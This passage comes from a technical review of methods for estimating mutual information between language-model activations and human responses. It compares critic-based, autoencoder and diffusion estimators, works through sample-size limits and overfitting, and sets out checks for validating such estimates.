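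Abdelaleem and colleagues say that many classical methods are practical only up to around ten dimensions in total. Distinguishing five levels in each of ten dimensions gives 5¹⁰ cells, or nearly ten million, and the sample has to be much larger than that.

### When mutual information adds anything to correlation

An early comparison found little difference between correlation and mutual information. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. They paired the units of two networks to maximize the total correlation between partners, then repeated the matching with mutual information. Of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer, seven stayed the same. Li and colleagues concluded that correlation was adequate and that using mutual information instead would not change their findings.

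This result may not hold for human data. The best-matched units were near copies of each other, so the relationship between them was almost linear, and the two measures should agree in that case. The relationship between a unit's activation and a reading time may be less simple.

For a Gaussian pair, mutual information increases with the strength of the correlation, so both measures rank units in the same order. A rank correlation usually captures a relationship in which one variable tends to rise or fall steadily with the other. Mutual information can also handle relationships that change direction and variables with no natural order, and it can detect a unit that predicts how variable people's responses are but not their average.

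Correlation is often better than estimated mutual information at detecting weak effects. With 1,000 independent rows, a correlation of 0.1 is about three times its standard error. The corresponding mutual information is 0.005 nats, but using ten bins per variable biases the estimate by 0.04 nats, eight times as much.

For a single unit and a continuous response, a sensible check is to calculate both the rank-based Gaussian estimate and the KSG estimate on the same rows. The Gaussian estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information in large samples. If the KSG estimate exceeds it by clearly more than the sampling error, the two variables depend on each other in a way that correlation doesn't capture, and a scatter plot should help show how. If the two estimates agree, the correlation is enough to describe the dependence.

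## Estimators for thousands of activations

A layer of a language model has thousands of units, and nearest-neighbour methods fail with far fewer dimensions than that. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested KSG, a nearest-neighbour estimator, on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits of information. The estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits, and extrapolating to larger samples did not correct them. Most methods for data of this size train a neural network to find the features that matter. Some networks learn to recognise which response goes with which activations, while others learn to compress the activations or remove noise from them.

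### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Critic-based methods train a neural network, the critic, to give higher scores, T(h,a), to true pairs of responses and activations than to shuffled pairs. A true pair consists of a response and the activations for the same stimulus, so true pairs follow the joint distribution p(h,a). The researcher makes shuffled pairs by matching responses with activations at random, so these pairs follow p(h)p(a).

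A theorem by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan turns these scores into a lower bound on the mutual information. For any critic,

I(H;A) ≥ E_joint[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp T],

where each E is an average over the pairs named. To see why, write Z for E_shuffled[exp T] and use the critic to build a new distribution,

q(h,a) = p(h) p(a) exp[T(h,a)] / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives T = ln[q(h,a)/(p(h)p(a))] + ln Z, so the bound equals the average of ln[q(h,a)/(p(h)p(a))] over true pairs. Subtracting this from the definition of mutual information leaves

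I(H;A) − (E_joint[T] − ln Z) = E_joint[ln p(h,a) − ln q(h,a)].

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy of q minus the entropy of the true distribution p. This difference is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, which happens when T is the pointwise mutual information plus any constant.

In the acceptability example, suppose a critic assigns +1 when the unit's state matches the answer and −1 when it does not. True pairs match 80% of the time, so their average score is 0.6. Shuffled pairs match half the time, so Z is (e + 1/e)/2 = 1.543, and its logarithm is 0.434. The bound is 0.6 − 0.434 = 0.166 nats, or 0.240 bits. The best critic assigns ln 1.6 to a match and ln 0.4 to a mismatch, which makes Z equal to 1 and gives the full 0.278 bits.

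### MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE

MINE (mutual information neural estimation, 2018) trains the critic to maximise the bound itself and returns the maximum it reaches. A few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the bound's average of exp T. If the true information is I nats, the best critic gives true pairs an average score of I, but at most a fraction e⁻ᴵ of shuffled pairs score that high. At 8 bits, this is at most one pair in 256. A small sample may contain none or several, so the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. The logarithm of a sample average is also too low on average, which makes the estimate too high, so MINE is not guaranteed to give a lower bound in practice.

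In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a ten-layer critic of this kind to estimate the mutual information between the activations of successive layers in GPT-2 XL and other models. They needed over 300,000 samples for a good estimate and processed 300,000 of them in a single batch. The Natural Stories reading data have activations for only 10,256 words.

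The results also illustrate the problem with injective models. One dataset contained 303,600 different lists of four countries. If the lists are equally common, two injective layers share log₂ 303,600 ≈ 18.2 bits, whatever the model. Chen and colleagues subtracted the information that layers share about single words, which also does not depend on the model, and found that the difference grew with model size. The exact difference would be constant, so I suspect that the estimate grew because the critic could find the dependence more easily in larger models.

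SMILE (2019) limits the effect of extreme scores by clipping them to between −τ and τ before taking exponentials. With τ = 5, the setting Abdelaleem and colleagues used, no shuffled pair can contribute more than e⁵ ≈ 148 to the average. Lee and Rhee (2024) explain in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* that SMILE clips only when it computes the estimate. It trains the critic with an ordinary classification loss for telling true pairs from shuffled ones. Clipping reduces the variance, but it can make the subtracted term too small and the estimate too high.

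InfoNCE (2018) turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. From a batch of B pairs, it takes one response and scores it against all B activation vectors, only one of which belongs with it. The objective, which is also the estimate, is

(1/B) Σᵢ ln [ exp T(hᵢ,aᵢ) / ( (1/B) Σⱼ exp T(hᵢ,aⱼ) ) ].

The sum in the denominator includes the true pair's own term, so the ratio can't exceed the batch size B, and the estimate can't exceed ln B nats. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, even if the true value is 50 bits. Raising this ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch. However, InfoNCE is much more stable than MINE.

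This ceiling is a serious problem for comparing two layers, but not for most human variables. Yes/no answers and ratings, even averaged over 25 people, share far less than 7 bits with any model's activations. For human variables, the ceiling matters mainly when H is something the text determines in detail or a rich recording such as brain activity.

All of these methods overfit when data are scarce. When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained critics on only 256 pairs, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value without levelling off, while the estimate on held-out data rose and then collapsed. They therefore stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate at that point, arguing that the held-out estimate is too low on average.

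### The form of the critic

A joint critic feeds the response and the activations into one network, which can represent any interaction between them. A separable critic uses one network for the response and another for the activations. Each network produces a short vector called an embedding, and the score is the dot product of the two. For InfoNCE with a batch of 128, a joint critic has to process all 16,384 combinations, whereas a separable critic processes 128 responses and 128 activation vectors and then takes dot products. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE with a joint critic was impractically slow on raw images.

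A separable critic also lets the researcher vary the length of the embeddings. If they are too short, the critic captures only part of the dependence between H and A. Abdelaleem and colleagues lengthen them until the mutual information estimate stops rising. The length at which it levels off indicates how many underlying variables connect H and A.

Gaussian data don't require a neural network, because the best critic is a quadratic function of the two variables and the Donsker–Varadhan bound reduces to the canonical correlation formula. The linear method is therefore a natural baseline for any critic.

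Abdelaleem and colleagues also propose a probabilistic critic. Each of its two networks outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian and samples the embedding from it, and the training objective penalises distributions far from a standard Gaussian. This makes it harder for the critic to memorise training examples by giving each one its own precise embedding. When the true information was 8 bits, ordinary SMILE overestimated it badly as the sample grew, while SMILE with a probabilistic critic was accurate from about 100 samples. At 4 bits, ordinary critics did as well as probabilistic ones.

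Making the network larger is a less reliable fix. Lee and Rhee found that greater capacity did not guarantee greater accuracy, and Foresti and colleagues found that network size had little effect. But widening the critic's hidden layers from 16 to 256 units raised Abdelaleem and colleagues' estimate from 0.69 to 0.99 nats on a three-dimensional version of the spiral task, where the true value is 1.02 nats. A very small critic can evidently be too simple for a strongly nonlinear relationship.

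### Whether the number of activations matters

Encouragingly for this field, the number of samples needed may depend on the latent dimension (the number of underlying variables through which H and A depend on each other) rather than on the number of activations. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested this by generating ten pairs of correlated variables that shared 4 bits in total. They then passed the ten variables on each side through a fixed random network with 500 outputs. They recovered the 4 bits from a few hundred samples, fewer than the 500 entries in each vector.

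They then raised the latent dimension while keeping the total mutual information at 4 bits. With 100 latent variables and about 100,000 samples, the critic recovered only part of the information. With 500 latent variables, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. The information per pair of variables fell from 0.4 bits to 0.04 and then 0.008, which made each dependence much harder to detect.

They support this for Gaussian variables with an argument from random matrix theory, which is roughly as follows. If K pairs of latent variables each share an equal, small part of I nats of information, the squared correlation within a pair is about 2I/K. In a sample of N, chance produces correlations of about √(K/N) even between unrelated variables. The real correlations stand out only when their square, 2I/K, is larger than K/N, so N must grow in proportion to K²/I. That many samples are needed to detect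 any information at all, and an accurate estimate takes more. The argument also leaves out the extra data needed to learn which features of the activations correspond to the latent variables.

The test above may greatly understate the difficulty for language models, because all 500 numbers were functions of the ten latent variables, so the vectors contained almost nothing irrelevant. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) used vectors in which one pair of entries shared 1 bit and all the others were independent noise. Even with 10,000 samples, MINE could not get within 0.1 bits of the true value once each vector had 25 entries, and InfoNCE could not once each had 37. The latent dimension was one throughout, so the number of irrelevant entries mattered. A language model's layer is more like these vectors,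 because most of what it encodes about a text has little to do with how long people look at a word.

Results with images fall between these extremes. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired images of the same handwritten digit, rotating and rescaling one and adding background noise to the other. The two images shared only the digit's identity, which is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. From 16,384 pairs of 784-pixel images they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, but the method would underestimate with fewer than about 4,000 pairs. With noisy colour photographs of 3,072 values each, the estimate was still rising at around 100,000 samples when the critic took the pixels as input, but settled quickly at about 3 bits when it took the activations of a trained image classifier.

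This last result is promising for language models, whose activations also come from extensive training. But the classifier was trained to distinguish the same categories that the images shared, and language models aren't trained to predict reading times. Lee and Rhee found that critics remained accurate with vectors of up to 10,000 entries, including sentence vectors from BERT that shared only yes/no labels. But they used BERT vectors already fine-tuned on those labels, which made the labels easy to read off. When they used different layers of an image classifier, estimates were accurate for the upper layers but could be very inaccurate for the lower ones. A rise in estimated information from layer to layer could therefore come from the estimator alone.

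### Compressing the activations first

Another approach is to reduce the activations to a few numbers and then apply a low-dimensional method such as KSG. By the data-processing inequality, this reduction cannot raise the true mutual information and may lower it. The simplest tool is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most and keeps, for example, the first ten. It ignores H, so it discards even a direction that predicts people's responses perfectly if the activations vary little along it. The few tokens with enormous activations that de Varda and colleagues reported could also dominate the leading components.

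A neural autoencoder, which compresses a vector to a short code and reconstructs the vector from it, is more flexible but has the same weakness. Gowri and colleagues give the example of two variables that each have thousands of independent dimensions, where only one dimension of the first is related to one dimension of the second. Compressing each variable separately is unlikely to preserve that pair.

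Latent mutual information trains the compressions of H and A together. Separate encoders turn H and A into codes of eight numbers each by default. Four decoders then reconstruct H from its own code, A from its own code, H from A's code, and A from H's code. Training minimises the sum of the four squared errors. Including the last two errors favours codes that keep the information H and A share, because reducing the error in predicting one variable from the other's code reduces an upper limit on the information lost. After training on half of the data, the method applies KSG to the codes of the other half.

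With 2,000 samples, the estimates were stable for vectors of up to 5,000 entries, as long as only a few dimensions were related. In the test where MINE failed at 25 entries, this method needed at most 4,000 samples. Gowri and colleagues also applied it to 1,024-dimensional vectors from a protein language model. They estimated about 2.8 bits of mutual information between the vectors of proteins that act as signals and those of their receptors, and close to zero when they shuffled the pairs. They then confirmed that the vectors predict which proteins interact.

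Gowri and colleagues' method, latent mutual information, adds cross-predictions to avoid compressing each side independently. Abdelaleem and colleagues criticise it for independent compression, but that criticism is true of ordinary autoencoders, not of this method. The method still did badly in Abdelaleem and colleagues' test with ten latent variables, giving 0.65 bits from 256 samples and 1.6 bits from 16,384 when the true value was 4. Part of the reason may be that ten latent variables don't fit into a code of eight numbers, a limitation that Gowri and colleagues acknowledge. The codes also have to reconstruct the activations, which uses up space on features unrelated to H.

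### Estimators built on diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and developers use such models to generate images. The connection with mutual information is easiest to see in a method that Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *MMG*. They add Gaussian noise to one variable, X, and train a network to recover X from the noisy version, sometimes with the other variable, Y, as an extra input and sometimes without. If Y carries information about X, it helps the network remove the noise. The method measures the average squared error at every signal-to-noise ratio γ, and

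I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [ error without Y − error with Y ] dγ,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The information is half the area between the two error curves.

The formula gives the known result for Gaussian variables. Suppose X has variance 1 and correlation ρ with Y, so its variance given Y is v = 1 − ρ². The smallest possible errors are 1/(1 + γ) without Y and v/(1 + vγ) with it. Half the integral of their difference is ½ ln(1/v) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

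The formula requires the best possible network in both cases. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it subtracts one error from the other and an imperfect network can inflate either. Yu and colleagues replace the difference in errors with the squared distance between the two cleaned-up versions of X. This reduces the variance when the information is low but underestimates high values.

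An earlier method, MINDE (2024), compares scores instead of errors. A score here is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which points toward more probable data. MINDE learns the scores of X with and without Y and integrates the squared difference between them over the noising process. Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025) point out in *InfoBridge* that MINDE's formula omits a term that vanishes only if the noising process is infinitely long.

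The paper's own method, also called InfoBridge, avoids this term. It draws random paths that start at one member of a pair and end at the other. A network receives the starting point and a later point on the path, and predicts the direction the path must travel from there. It trains on true and shuffled pairs, with an extra input that indicates which kind each pair is. If the two variables are independent, the correct predictions are the same for both kinds. For a perfectly trained network, the mutual information equals the average squared difference between the two predictions, integrated over time and divided by twice the noise level of the paths.

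Unlike InfoNCE, these methods have no built-in ceiling on their estimates, and they do best when the variables share a lot of information. Kholkin and colleagues tested variables with up to 160 dimensions and true mutual information as high as 80. InfoBridge came closest to the high values, which MINE and InfoNCE could not reach. InfoBridge also did well on 1,024-entry protein vectors that shared only class labels. With 20,641 pairs, its mean error was 0.04, compared with 9.29 for a version of MINDE.

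These methods need a lot of data and computing. Both groups used 100,000 training samples in most tests, and Yu and colleagues trained for 290,000 to 390,000 steps. Abdelaleem and colleagues, by contrast, could train one critic on 16,000 images in about 20 seconds. Foresti and colleagues found that generative methods were the least efficient with small samples, where they tended to overestimate mutual information. They attribute the difficulty partly to the fact that these methods must learn each variable's full distribution, including the parts unrelated to the other variable.

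The table gives estimates for the same 500-dimensional vectors, which have ten latent variables and a true mutual information of 4 bits. GAN-DIME is a critic-based method that estimates mutual information directly from the critic's scores for true pairs.

| Method | Bits from 256 samples | Bits from 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE (Abdelaleem and colleagues' procedure) | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
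| GAN-DIME | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Latent mutual information | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| MINDE (two versions) | failed | 131 and 412 |

Abdelaleem and colleagues designed this test around the case that suits their procedure, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But an estimate of 412 bits is useless when the true value is 4.

The alternative in *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026) uses no neural networks. It builds the joint distribution from smaller pieces, each of which describes the dependence between two variables. A full model of 4,096 activations would need over 8 million pieces, so the method would probably be practical only after the activations are compressed.

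### A simple human variable and a wide layer

Researchers designed most of these methods for two complex variables that share many bits. A study of people and language models more often has one simple variable, such as a yes/no answer or a reading time, and a layer of several thousand units that shares a fraction of a bit with it.

For yes/no answers, a critic is equivalent to a classifier. The best critic is ln[p(h|a)/p(h)], which depends on the activations only through p(accept|a), the probability that people accept the sentence given those activations. This probability contains all the information the layer has about the answer. A researcher can therefore train a classifier to predict the answer and use the difference of cross-entropies as the estimate, which requires no shuffled pairs and has no ceiling. The classifier also learns from H how to compress the layer to a single number, whereas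 principal components are computed without H.

The same reasoning applies to diffusion methods. Mutual information is symmetric, so a researcher using Yu and colleagues' formula can add noise to the reading times and give the network the activations as the extra input. The network then models the distribution of a single number instead of several thousand. This makes the method another comparison between predicting H with the activations and without them.

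The size of the errors matters more than the choice of method. A correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual reading times corresponds to 0.068 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues' error bars of 0.1 to 0.2 bits are small next to 4 bits but larger than this entire effect. Foresti and colleagues report that critics stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but each variable in that test had only one dimension. With 4,096 activations and 10,000 independent rows, a linear regression explains about 41% of the variance in its training data even if the activations are unrelated to the reading times. The linear Gaussian estimate from those data would be about 0.38 bits, when the true value is zero.

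*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low estimate from MINE or InfoNCE does not show that the variables share little information, because both methods estimate lower bounds. Gowri and colleagues saw such underestimates with protein vectors whose labels shared up to 1 bit of information. With about 4,400 samples, the critic-based methods nearly always gave estimates close to zero, while latent mutual information gave estimates close to the true values.

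For a rating or a reading time, I would therefore start with a regularised linear predictor. I would then try a more flexible one, such as a small neural network or, for categories, the decision forests preferred to KSG in the same 2026 paper. If the flexible predictor does clearly better on held-out texts, I would add a critic, since the improvement suggests a nonlinear relationship that the linear predictor missed. The high-dimensional estimators are more useful when the human variable is complex, such as a brain recording or dozens of ratings of the same word, because no single prediction then captures what the variable shares with the activations.

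## How estimates go wrong and how to check them

Every estimator described so far returns a number, even when the data can't support one. When the true value was 4 bits, one method gave 1.6 bits and another gave 412. With real data nobody knows the true value, so researchers need other ways to recognise a bad estimate.

### How many samples an estimate needs

Abdelaleem and colleagues give a simple argument for why extra dimensions are so costly. Suppose that H and A together contain D numbers, that each number varies over a range of length R, and that the smallest details of the joint distribution have size r. Without further assumptions, a researcher needs samples in every region of that size, so the sample must be much larger than

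(R/r)ᴰ.

Estimating a distribution whose details are a fifth as wide as its range takes far more than 25 samples in two dimensions and far more than 625 in four. This is why classical methods of estimating mutual information often fail when the two variables have more than about ten dimensions in total. One reading time and 4,096 activations, with only two levels each, would require more than 10¹²³³ samples. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li and Tian, 2026) describes the same obstacle in recordings of large groups of neurons, and makes progress by assuming that the neurons respond independently once the stimulus is known.

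Any method that works with thousands of activations has to make some such assumption. For critics, the assumption is that the latent dimension is low. Brain data provide some evidence for this. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* compressed activations into a few dimensions chosen to predict brain recordings. Between 1% and 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough for full performance, and predicting recordings from people listening to a podcast took about 20 dimensions on average. It generally took hundreds of principal components, which are chosen without using the brain data, to do as well. But the method detects only linear relationships, and noisy recordings could hide many weak dimensions.

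The required sample also grows with the mutual information, as Foresti and colleagues show with an example. Let A be uniform between 0 and 1, and let H record which of n equal intervals A falls in. The mutual information is ln n nats, and the sample needs at least n points to include every interval, which is about 22,000 points at 10 nats. Strong dependence also makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, a small error in the correlation causes an error about ρ/(1 − ρ²) times as large in the mutual information. This factor is 0.33 at a correlation of 0.3 and 50 at a correlation of 0.99.

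Single human responses largely avoid these two problems because they share so little information with any other variable. However, the errors in an estimate can be as large as the shared information being measured.

Detecting dependence takes fewer samples than learning the whole joint distribution. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many independent samples it takes to distinguish zero information from at least ε when both variables are discrete. If A has K_A values and H has K_H, with K_A the larger, the number is on the order of

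min { K_A^(3/4) K_H^(1/4) / ε , K_A^(2/3) K_H^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) },

apart from logarithmic factors. For activations sorted into 100 clusters, six-point ratings and an ε of 0.05 nats, this gives about 1,000, ignoring constants. With four times as many clusters, the number rises less than threefold.

### Information that overfitting creates

Suppose a researcher regresses people's ratings on 500 activations, using 1,000 independent rows, and the ratings are unrelated to the activations, so the true mutual information is zero. After subtracting their average, the ratings form a vector in a 999-dimensional space. The regression can reproduce the part of that vector that lies along the 500 directions the activations supply. Because the ratings are unrelated to the activations, this part accounts for 500/999 of the variance on average. The R² on these rows is therefore about 0.5, which the Gaussian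 formula converts to half a bit.

The table shows how the invented information shrinks as the sample grows.

| Independent rows | R² on the rows used for fitting | Bits | R² on new rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.076 | −0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 | −0.03 |

A real correlation of 0.3 is worth 0.068 bits, so even with ten rows per activation the invented information exceeds a typical real effect.

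Testing on new rows exposes the problem, but it doesn't give the true value either. If the activations explained 9% of the variance, the regression with 1,000 rows would have an R² of about 0.54 on the rows used for fitting and −0.82 on new ones. The negative figure means this fit is useless, even though the activations are informative. Penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, reduces the problem considerably.

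Overfitting can also make larger models look more human. With 10,000 rows and no real relationship, a layer of 1,600 activations appears to share 0.13 bits with the ratings, while a layer of 4,096 appears to share 0.38 bits, as calculated earlier.

Critics also overfit. Abdelaleem and colleagues' stopping rule reports a training estimate and relies on the critic being close to the best possible one. In their experiments, the estimates never significantly exceeded the true mutual information. But the true value was at least several tenths of a bit in most of those experiments, so a held-out score is safer for weaker effects.

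### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

Some estimators aim to guarantee that the true value is at least as high as the estimate. McAllester and Stratos proved that no such guarantee can go very far. Take any procedure that turns N independent pairs into a number B. Suppose that, whatever the distribution of the data, B is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and every N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

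B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

The proof relies on the fact that the mutual information of discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one. A guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is therefore also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. Suppose H has an enormous number of possible values. Now build a second variable that keeps the kN² most common values, where k is a constant, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. This second variable has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most

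ln(2kN²) = 2 ln N + ln 2k.

In a sample of N, the rare values of either variable hardly ever occur twice, just as people in a small group seldom share a birthday. The two variables therefore produce the same patterns of repetition, and you can't tell which one a sample came from. The guarantee must also hold for the second variable, so B can't exceed that variable's entropy, even when the data come from the first. Setting k to 34 gives the stated probability and makes ln(2k) equal to 4.2, which is within the 5 nats allowed. The same limit applies to continuous variables, because sorting their values into bins can approximate the true information as closely as desired.

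The theorem's limit is 18.8 nats for 1,000 pairs and 23.4 nats for 10,000. A six-point rating has an entropy of at most ln 6, or 1.8 nats, so the limit is too high to affect studies of ratings, yes/no answers or typical reading times.

This sample-size limit matters when H is high-dimensional, such as a brain recording with thousands of channels or everything a person wrote. The earlier estimate of 54.7 bits between English sentences and their German translations is about 38 nats. A distribution-free method would need at least about 14 million pairs to guarantee a lower bound that high, and about 10²² pairs for the 106 nats in McAllester and Stratos's Gaussian test.

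The theorem still allows accurate estimates without a guarantee, and guarantees that depend on an assumption such as Gaussian data. But it contradicts the claim, in the paper that introduced MINE, that a modest number of samples is enough. McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a misapplied inequality.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

Researchers often estimate the mutual information for every layer and report the highest estimate. This inflates the result, because the highest estimate tends to be one that chance has raised. If 32 layers carry the same information and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits, the highest estimate will be about 0.04 bits too high on average. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real inflation should be smaller.

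Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. They chose a layer using validation data and scored it on separate test data. Their selection penalty is

π = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data).

Across 36 cases, the penalty averaged 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was at most 0.191. In nine cases, choosing the layer by its test score reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer beat the output layer.

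The inflation can also distort comparisons between models, because a model with more layers has more chances at a high score. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* raises this concern about its own results. Among its models, the number of layers correlated at 0.94 with the number of parameters, so choosing the best layer could by itself make larger models look more brain-like. As a check, the researchers chose each model's layer using four fifths of the participants and scored it on the rest.

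Selecting settings doesn't always inflate scores. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used activations to predict whether a model's answers were correct, and compared its ordinary scores with those from a procedure that chose settings using only the training data. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another. However, the ordinary scores used a fixed eight dimensions instead of the best-scoring number, so there was less selection to correct.

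Separate test data help only if they are independent of the training data. Randomly splitting neighbouring sentences between the two sets breaks this independence and can largely reverse the ranking of a model's layers. In Feghhi and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 XL, random splits favoured the early and late layers, but the middle layers predicted brain responses best when the researchers held out whole passages.

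### Comparing models and groups

Two accurate estimates can differ even when behaviour depends on activations in the same way. Suppose that in two collections of texts, people's ratings equal a unit's activation plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. If the activation is also Gaussian, with a variance of 4 in the first collection and 1 in the second, the mutual information is ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits in the first and ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits in the second. The first estimate is higher because the activation varies more in that collection while the noise stays the same.

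Gohil and colleagues raise a related problem. Estimating mutual information separately in each group ignores differences between the groups' averages, because each estimate is conditional on group membership. They propose cross mutual information, which scores data against a separate reference distribution. To estimate it, a researcher can fit the two predictors used earlier, one with the activations and one without, on reference data and score both on each group. A negative value means that the relationship learned from the reference data makes predictions for that group worse.

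Cross mutual information helps with some differences between groups but not others. Suppose a unit's activation has a variance of 1 in two equally large collections, but its average is 3 points higher in one. Separate estimates give 0.5 bits for each collection. With a Gaussian reference fitted to both collections together, each scores 1.04 bits, because the difference in averages now counts as information. In the earlier example, where the variances were 4 and 1, a pooled reference gives 1.21 and 0.59 bits. The gap is almost as large as before, so cross mutual information doesn't correct for a difference in spread. Matching the texts would be a better remedy.

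The reference data also have to cover the test data. When Gohil and colleagues tested points outside the range of the reference data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.26 nats between samples. They suggest checking whether test points lie much further from their nearest reference points than reference points lie from each other.

Cross mutual information suits comparisons between groups of people or texts when the model stays the same. It can't directly compare two models, because their activations are different variables that don't share a joint distribution with H. Comparing models is simpler if the researcher gives both the same texts and scores them on the same held-out responses. The uncertainty about H is then the same for both, so the difference in information is the average of log q₁(h|a₁) − log q₂(h|a₂), where the subscripts denote the two models.

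### A procedure for checking an estimate

The first step is to hold out whole texts, and people as well if the claim is about new people. Holding out people alone is not enough, because everyone who reads a word is paired with the same activations, which almost always identify the word in its context. In the Natural Stories data, which has ten stories and 181 readers, a flexible predictor could memorise each word's average reading time from 150 people and then predict the other 31 people's times very well, without learning anything that applies to new words. A stricter test would train on eight stories and 150 people, and score on the remaining two stories and 31 people. Any choice of layer, penalty or network size should use only the training portion.

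*A Low-Rank Space* used brain recordings from all participants but one to find the useful directions in the model's activations, then fitted only the final map to the remaining participant's recordings. In two of the three datasets, these directions worked about as efficiently as directions learned with that participant's data included.

Next, the researcher breaks the pairing between H and A and repeats the analysis to see what estimate unrelated data produce. This catches some errors immediately. In Foresti and colleagues' tests on image data that shared no information, one version of the diffusion-based method MINDE was off by 0.06 to 0.07 nats, which is more than a real correlation of 0.3 would produce (0.047 nats). Another version was off by about 4 nats.

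The shuffling has to keep neighbouring rows together. In the earlier example of two slowly changing series, 1,000 rows were equivalent to only 106 independent rows. An ordinary shuffle destroys the slow changes, so it produces chance correlations of about 0.03, while the real series would produce about 0.10 by chance. A correlation of 0.1 would then look like strong evidence even though it is typical of chance. One solution is to swap the responses to whole texts. Another is to shift the entire series of responses by a random amount and move the responses pushed off the end to the beginning, as *A Low-Rank Space* did when selecting recording sites.

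If b of m shuffled analyses give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Four texts can be shuffled into only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. Each shuffled analysis should include the choice of layer, since the real analysis did. At 20 seconds per critic, 200 shuffles take a little over an hour for one layer.

Subtracting the average shuffled value from the estimate is only partly justified, because shuffling measures the error when there is no dependence, and the error can be quite different when there is some. An estimate well above the shuffled values may also have an uninteresting explanation, such as word length. Ruling that out requires the comparison with a baseline described earlier.

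The third check is to see how the estimate changes with the sample size, N. Many estimators have an error roughly proportional to 1/N. If a researcher divides the data into γ equal parts and averages the estimates from the parts, the error in the average is roughly proportional to γ. The averages for different values of γ therefore fall close to a straight line when plotted against γ, and extending the line to γ = 0 removes most of the error.

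For example, suppose two Gaussian variables share 0.047 nats of information and each is sorted into ten bins. With 2,000 samples, the upward bias is about 0.020 nats, so the estimate is 0.067. Splitting the samples into two halves of 1,000 doubles the bias, and the average estimate rises to 0.088. If 0.067 and 0.088 are plotted against 1/N, where N is the number of samples used for each estimate, extending the line to 1/N = 0 gives 0.047, ignoring the information that binning discards.

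Abdelaleem and colleagues vary γ from 1 to 10 and test whether the line is straight by fitting a curve a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀ and calculating |a₂/a₁|. If this ratio exceeds 0.1, they drop the smallest subsets and try again. If only values of γ up to 5 remain, they report the estimate as unreliable. They advise against extending a curved line, because a large squared term suggests that higher-order terms are large too. With human data, the parts should consist of whole texts. Ten stories allow ten parts at most, and differences between stories will then scatter the points around the line.

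The estimate can be wrong even when the line is straight. Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the check to GAN-DIME, a critic-based estimator, with 16,384 samples. The line was nearly straight and gave 3.51 ± 0.06 bits, but the true value was 4 bits, about eight error bars higher.

Synthetic data with a known answer can reveal this kind of error, provided that they resemble the real data. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the real activations and invent the human responses. For yes/no answers, the researcher picks a function that assigns each text i a probability of acceptance pᵢ based on its activations, then draws random answers with those probabilities. If the activations differ between texts, the true mutual information for this set of texts is

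I = H₂(average of pᵢ) − average of H₂(pᵢ),

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability p. If half of the texts have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The estimator should recover roughly that value from the same number of texts and answers as in the real study. It is worth trying a linear function, a nonlinear one and one that gives every text the same probability, for which the answer is zero. The invented responses should also include consistent differences between people and between texts, because the real ones do. Foresti and colleagues construct part of their benchmark in a similar way, by imposing a known dependence on real images.

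The last check compares the neural estimate with the Gaussian estimate. If a neural estimator gives a lower value than a linear predictor on the same held-out rows, it has missed part of a linear relationship. If it gives a higher value, the difference may come from a real nonlinear relationship, which a flexible predictor should be able to confirm. The Gaussian estimate also needs held-out data when both variables are high-dimensional. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied canonical correlation analysis to their 500-dimensional vectors, the estimate rose with every pair of canonical variables they included and went past the true value.

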